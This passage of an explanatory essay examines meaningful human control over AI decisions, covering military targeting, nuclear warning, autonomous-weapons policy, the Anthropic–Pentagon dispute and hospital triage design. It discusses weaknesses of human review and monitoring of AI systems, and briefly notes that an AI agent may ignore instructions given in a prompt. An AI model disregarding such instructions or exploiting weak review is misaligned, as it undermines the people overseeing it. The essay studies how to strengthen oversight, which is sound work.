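Both accounts could be partly true, because a procedure can require an independent examination that officers under pressure complete in 20 seconds. Outsiders can't inspect the files, so nobody has publicly established how often the officers rejected a wrong recommendation. But if their check was the one *+972* describes, it could catch only one kind of error. If the software had confused a male teacher with a militant, the check would never lead officers to reject the recommendation.

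At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, the same work would take more than 12 years of eight-hour days without a day off. An army that wants each name examined properly therefore has to limit the number of targets or employ far more analysts, as with the office work discussed earlier.

A 2026 column in The Straits Times questioned how much real-time control people can have when militaries cut the time between finding and attacking a target from hours to minutes or even seconds. It concluded that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it.

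### Nuclear launch

A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves leaders only minutes to respond to a warning. If speed were all that mattered, this would favour automation, as it does for a ship's defences.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches, so in effect it was tracking the wrong property, like the classifier that detected snow.

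A leader could try to keep control by setting strict limits in advance, like the commander at sea. She could order automatic retaliation only if several independent sensors agreed that a large attack was under way. She might then meet the tracing condition, but tracking would be much harder because nobody can list beforehand every fact that should stop a nuclear war, and designers can't learn from earlier uses of the system. The harm from wrongly sinking a ship is limited to that ship, while a mistaken launch could start an exchange that kills millions, so it is far more important here than at sea to allow the few minutes a person needs to decide.

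The United States and China have accepted the need for human control over nuclear weapons, at least for the final decision to use them. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them.

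The Lima statement is a political commitment by two leaders, one of whom has left office. It is not a treaty, provides for no inspections, and does not include Russia. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the analysis that comes before it. A president with five minutes and a single AI-generated assessment would have formal authority over the launch but could do little to check whether the warning was another false alarm caused by reflections off clouds.

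### The military case for autonomy

Armed forces want autonomous weapons for reasons besides speed, including resistance to jamming. A remotely controlled drone needs a radio link, and an enemy who blocks it can make the drone crash or miss. A drone that can complete its attack alone is much harder to stop. Wood and colleagues discuss this as "last mile targeting", for weapons that have only limited autonomy or have lost contact with their operators.

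The loss of human control is small if the operator has picked a particular tank and the drone only follows it for the final few hundred metres. It is larger if the drone looks for another tank when the first one disappears. Drones can also withstand jamming without autonomy. In Ukraine, both sides fly some drones connected by long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect, although the cables limit the drones' range and can break.

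Autonomous weapons could also be more precise. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot feels no fear or anger and need not protect itself, so it could wait for better information where a frightened soldier would shoot. At a meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that such weapons could do much to reduce harmful effects under humanitarian law.

That is possible, but the comparison has to include how often armies use the weapons. If an autonomous weapon halves civilian deaths per attack but leads armies to attack three times as often, total civilian deaths rise by half. The International Committee of the Red Cross also objects that these weapons, unlike a bullet, can be unpredictable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

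### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy allows for all these uses. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

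American officials have explained that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon can be enough. This fits the case of the commander at sea. The weakness is that the department that wants the weapon also decides what is "appropriate".

Countries have discussed stricter wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked from a shared draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The December version calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it, including measures that match the commander's limits almost exactly: limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and a guarantee that people can deactivate the weapon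 in time.

An earlier draft of the rolling text included a sentence that would also have covered weapons needing only nominal human input after activation. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported that sentence as protection against loopholes. The sentence would have stopped a government from exempting a weapon by adding a person just to press a button. The December 2025 version doesn't include it.

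Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for more, as the table shows.

| | Directive 3000.09 | December 2025 draft | Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Appropriate levels of human judgement | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Meaningful human control, or an equivalent term |
| How to meet it | Design, testing and senior review | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | The same limits, plus effects that those responsible can predict, trace and explain |
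| Weapons that inherently lack control | No separate ban | No separate ban | Banned |

The group adopted its final report by consensus at the start of September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it, and the report lost its references to ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability and explainability. Just before the talks ended, Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". At a later preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described the requirement as one of control and human judgement.

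The wording could matter because software can also control a weapon, but governments that agreed on it already interpret it differently. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of control, while Austria wanted a protocol separating acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

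The report does settle what makes a weapon autonomous. The chair explained that it depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon that chooses among all the tanks in an area therefore counts as autonomous. He contrasted this with an attack on a particular formation that personnel have identified.

### Two more years of talks

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. By September, 76 states had supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

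On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, without promising that it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group can recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

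Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside this convention. A month before the conference, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. Governments that could not get a full ban on landmines through the convention agreed to one separately in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything that passes by consensus, but it would not bind countries that refused to join, which would probably include the leading developers.

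### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department raised the question of who should set limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department but would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use them for all lawful purposes.

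In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

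The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final judgment.

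If Anthropic and the department meant what they said, neither wanted to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons at that time. They disagreed about who could change that policy later. The department can revise or waive its own directive, but it would need Anthropic's agreement to change a contract.

Legitimacy is a serious argument for the government's position. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. The tracing condition supports Anthropic's position. If the developer knows that a model is unreliable and the commander overestimates it, nobody has the understanding that meaningful control requires. The developer therefore has good reason to disclose its test results, and to refuse a sale if the buyer ignores them, but this does not give it authority over what weapons the country should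 have.

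## Designing review so that human judgement affects the result

A commander who limits a weapon's area and duration before launch has already decided much of what it can do. A hospital makes similar choices when it installs software, and it has more time to test them. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 letters a week from family doctors referring patients to specialists. Software reads each letter and recommends either an urgent appointment, within two weeks, or a routine one, within four months. If a consultant (a senior specialist) approves all 1,000 recommendations at a few seconds each, she has formal authority but little influence over the decisions. The hospital can give her more influence by changing which letters she reads, when she sees the recommendation, what information comes with it, and what the software may do without her. It can also measure whether her review catches mistakes.

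### Which cases reach a person

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a program either answers a question itself or passes it to an expert. Older methods gave every handover the same fixed penalty, so the program kept any case where its confidence was high enough. Madras and colleagues (2018) also took account of how well the expert would do. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a classifier, which gives answers, together with a rejector, which picks the cases to hand over. If all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for using the expert, the best rejector hands over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

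A hospital also has to pay for the expert's time. For a particular letter, let *s* be the chance that the software is wrong, *h* the chance that the consultant would be wrong, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of her review. (In the earlier formula for override rates, *c* was the correct override rate.) Leaving the letter to the software has an expected cost of *sL*. Referring it to her has an expected cost of *hL* + *c*. Referral is therefore cheaper when

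*s* > *h* + *c*/*L*.

*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same kind of two-part penalty for handing a decision to an expert, with one part for the expert's errors and another for consulting her.

Suppose the consultant is wrong 4 per cent of the time and a review costs £50. If the hospital values the loss from a mistake about possible bowel cancer at £10,000, the threshold is 0.04 + 50/10,000 = 0.045, so she should read any such letter on which the software has more than a 4.5 per cent chance of error. If a mistake about a hearing test causes a loss of £500, the threshold is 0.04 + 50/500 = 0.14. When the software's chance of error on a hearing test is between 4 and 14 per cent, she would be more accurate than the software, but her time would cost more than the errors she prevented.

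The gain from dividing the work can be large. Suppose the software has a 1 per cent chance of error on each of 850 of the week's letters and a 20 per cent chance on each of the other 150. It would make about 38.5 errors alone, and the consultant would make 40 alone. If she takes the 150 hard letters and the software keeps the rest, she would make about 6 errors and the software 8.5, for a total of 14.5.

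Training the software first and then comparing its confidence with the expert's can fail. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case in which the data contain two groups, the expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to learn both. If developers train the classifier on everything, it does badly on both groups. Training it together with the rejector, the component that decides which cases go to the expert, lets it learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to her. But the software then depends on that expert, and if she retires, the hospital is left with a program that never learned to handle her cases.

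The referral rule also needs a good estimate of *s* for each letter. Suppose 50 of the 850 easy letters come from a new clinic whose forms the software misreads. The software still reports a 1 per cent chance of error for these letters, but the true figure is 30 per cent. The week's errors double from 14.5 to 29, and the consultant sees none of the 50 letters because their reported chance of error is too low for referral.

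Her own error rate can change too. She now reads only hard letters, so a figure of 4 per cent from her ordinary work may be too low. If she were wrong on 20 per cent of them, her review would add nothing. Tiredness can also increase her errors. If a longer queue raised *h* from 4 to 12 per cent, the threshold for possible cancer would rise from 4.5 to 12.5 per cent. The hospital needs to keep recalculating the threshold, because lowering it sends her more letters, which may make her less accurate.

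For grave errors such as a late cancer diagnosis, the threshold depends little on the exact cost, which nobody knows. Raising *L* from £10,000 to £100,000 lowers the threshold only from 4.5 to 4.05 per cent, because it can't fall below *h*. The cost matters much more for moderate harms such as a delayed hearing test. The formula also leaves out losses that are not errors. A patient who gets the right appointment may still object that no doctor read her letter, and a hospital that takes this objection seriously has to address it separately.

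### When she sees the recommendation

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs, in which people had to ask for the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

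A hospital should therefore expect some staff to try to get round such a step. A consultant in a hurry could type "routine" for every letter to unlock the recommendation. Answering first also does not guarantee independence, since it did not help the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with them. Twenty-seven doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers. The system could also compare the two analyses and criticise each diagnosis. Graders scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed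 next steps without knowing where each answer came from.

| Arrangement | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75 |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82 |
| AI first, then doctor | 85 |
| AI alone | 87 |

Both groups did significantly better than doctors without AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

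This is weak evidence for always showing the recommendation first. The model scored higher than the unaided doctors on these cases, so drawing doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects better against bad advice. Among the doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered them in 12.

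Part of that group's 7-point gain may also come from considering the case a second time, since the score of 75 comes from the same doctors' first answers. Everett and colleagues call the study exploratory, and the doctors worked from written summaries without questioning or examining patients.

The order also affected the model's answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the prompt. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first and 3 per cent when the model did. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently, but the doctors' answers seem to have influenced its list.

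The hospital can prevent this by running the software before the consultant opens the letter and hiding the result until she has recorded her view, so that neither can influence the other. Answering first took doctors in the trial about a minute longer per case, a difference that was not significant. An extra minute on each of the 150 hard letters would add two and a half hours to her week, which is manageable, but on all 1,000 letters it would add almost 17 hours.

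### What comes with the recommendation

An explanation is evidence for a recommendation only if wrong recommendations tend to come with worse explanations. Suppose the software is right about 80 per cent of the hard letters, and its reasons sound convincing for 95 per cent of its right answers and 85 per cent of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing explanation, the consultant should think that the chance of a right answer is

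(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) ≈ 0.82.

The explanation should have raised her confidence by only 2 points. If it makes her 95 per cent sure instead, she will stop checking letters she ought to check. Language models are especially likely to cause this overconfidence because they can write fluent reasons for either answer.

The consultant has a better chance of finding a mistake if she can see the original evidence. One doctor in the trial corrected the model's claim that a patient had a fever, because the case notes recorded a temperature of 99.6 °F, which is below the usual definition of a fever. A doctor who had only the model's summary could not have done so. The consultant should therefore see the family doctor's letter and the patient's test results as well as the software's account of them.

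Even the full letter may leave out something important. If the family doctor forgot to mention that the patient had lost weight, the software and the consultant will both miss it. The consultant needs a quick way to get information the software never had, such as a phone number that the family doctor answers.

Listing alternatives can direct a reviewer's attention. Everett and colleagues' system listed five possible diagnoses, although doctors had to give only three. When the choice is between two appointments, the software could state what would change its recommendation, for example "routine, unless the patient has lost weight". This gives the reviewer something specific to check, but she may check only that and skim the part of the letter that mentions bleeding.

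An uncertainty figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 10 per cent of the recommendations given a 10 per cent chance of error turn out to be wrong. The hospital can check this against its own records. It could also run the software several times on each letter and flag any letter that gets different answers, since the model in the trial sometimes gave different diagnoses for the same case. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

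Somebody also has to check that the system displays what it is meant to. In 10 per cent of the trial's cases in which the doctor answered first, the system failed to show its comparison of the two analyses. A hospital that relies on such a comparison should block approval when it is missing.

### What the software may do without asking

If the software has no permission to delete a letter, the consultant doesn't have to notice a request to delete one. Singapore's government takes this approach in its guidance for organisations that use AI agents, launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the guidance as a set of recommended measures and emphasises that people are ultimately accountable.

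IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the document itself, from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, and to consider whether its actions are easy to reverse. It also says that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale, so organisations should choose the points at which a person must approve an action. It suggests four kinds:

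- high-stakes actions, including final decisions in health care or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Keeping the list short also helps reviewers refuse dangerous requests. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people refused fewer dangerous commands after answering many requests.

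At the hospital, the software needs to read letters and propose a priority, but it does not need to delete letters, turn patients away or write to them. The hospital might also let it raise a priority by itself, but have someone check a sample of its routine decisions within two weeks, while a correction can still help. Moving a patient to an earlier appointment is easy to reverse, although it uses a place that somebody else may need. Moving her to the routine list is easy to reverse at first, but after three months a tumour may have spread.

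In its May 2026 revision of the framework, IMDA recommends limits enforced by the computer system over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may not follow. It also suggests refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. That is sensible for a payment, but a hospital can't treat inaction as safe. A letter left unread while the consultant is away for a long weekend may be about cancer. The default should be to pass the letter to another doctor, or to book the earlier appointment and keep it until somebody has read the letter.

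A doctor's corrections must also last. Liu and Xu argue that when she disputes an AI system's conclusion, the system must let her change it and then put the revised result into effect. Software that recalculates every priority overnight, for example, could replace her "urgent" with its own "routine", and she might never find out.

### Testing whether the review works

As in the off-switch game, a hospital consultant's veto over an AI's recommendation has value only if her decision depends on whether the recommendation is good. The hospital can measure how strongly her decisions depend on this, although Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum.

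IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. Its framework notes that few rejections may indicate rubber-stamping, and that fast responses may indicate fatigue or automation bias. Both are reasons to investigate, but an organisation can't tell what the override rate should be without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

The hospital can test whether consultants catch wrong recommendations by planting some. It takes old letters for which later tests established the right priority, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them into the consultant's queue. Airports use a similar method, inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The software has to remove the planted letters before anybody books an appointment, and the consultants should know that the hospital does this.

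The test needs a fair number of letters with planted errors. If she catches 16 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. At five planted letters a week, reaching 100 takes 20 weeks. The hospital should also count the correct recommendations that she overturns.

Planted errors have two weaknesses. First, they make errors more common, so the consultant may be more alert than usual. One answer is to keep planting a few permanently, so that the alertness lasts. Second, testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. A consultant who catches every planted cancer letter may still miss the fault that affects letters from the new clinic.

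If the measured rate is low, her working conditions may be the cause. Reading 150 letters a week at ten minutes each takes 25 hours, which won't fit around a full schedule of clinics. The hospital has to reserve that time and limit her queue. When more letters arrive than she can read properly, it should bring in another doctor instead of expecting her to read faster.

She also needs to be able to disagree without being penalised. Her managers should investigate mistaken overrides and mistaken approvals in the same way, and should not discipline her for an override she made for a good reason, even if it turns out badly. Otherwise a good result on the planted letters may not carry over to real ones, where she can be penalised for disagreeing.

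Regular practice without the software keeps her skills up and gives the hospital a current figure for *h*, which it needs to set the referral threshold. Patients might get worse decisions during practice if the software is more accurate than she is. The hospital can avoid most of this harm by using old letters, or by comparing her answers with the software's before it books anything.

Patients and family doctors need a way to challenge the result. A letter offering a routine appointment could say that software set the priority, list the symptoms it took into account, and give the phone number of a person who can change the priority. A patient may then notice that the bleeding she reported is missing from the list. Appeals also help the hospital find errors early, since it might otherwise discover a cancer only at the wrongly delayed appointment four months later. But, as Huq pointed out,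 people with money or education are more likely to appeal, so appeals can't replace a random check of patients who don't.

### When to automate fully and when to leave AI out

Not every task needs a reviewer. In the revised framework, IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, divided up its computer support requests. Dayos scored each type of request by the harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. IMDA's account includes savings on licence fees but no error rates, so it illustrates a sensible method but doesn't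 show that the method works.

The same questions give the hospital different answers for different tasks.

| Task | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a letter to the right department | Software, with audit | Staff notice mistakes quickly and can correct them |
| Setting a priority, low chance of error | Software, with early audit and appeal | A review would cost more than the errors it prevented |
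| Setting a priority, higher chance of error | Consultant, who answers before seeing the recommendation | She is more accurate on these letters |
| Turning a referral away | Consultant | The patient may get no other care |
| Setting a priority for a very rare disease | Consultant without AI | There are too few letters to test the software |

Full automation with audit is also the better choice if tests show that the reviewer catches few errors and overturns many right answers, even under better conditions. Keeping her in place would reassure patients without protecting them, and leave her to take the blame. Her time would do more good in an audit. Suppose doctors carefully check a random 40 of the 850 easy letters each week. If the software's error rate really were 1 per cent, they would expect to find about four errors in ten weeks. With the fault affecting the new clinic's letters, they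 would expect about 11, many of them from that clinic. Somebody must then have the power to stop the software from handling the clinic's letters.

An audit doesn't help when there are too few cases to test the software. To be 95 per cent confident that the software's error rate is below 1 per cent, the hospital would need to see about 300 correct recommendations in a row, which would take more than seven years in a clinic with 40 referrals a year. If errors there are also serious and hard for a reviewer to spot, the hospital should not use the software in that clinic. Nor should it use the software for decisions that depend on hearing from the patient, such as whether to stop a treatment she may still want. A recommendation made before that conversation could influence the doctor without reflecting what the patient has to say.

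Leaving AI out also has risks. If letters wait three weeks before a consultant reads them, some urgent patients will come to harm in the queue. The hospital could use software only to move the most worrying letters to the top, while the consultant still reads every letter and sets every priority. That use needs testing too, because moving one letter up makes others wait longer.
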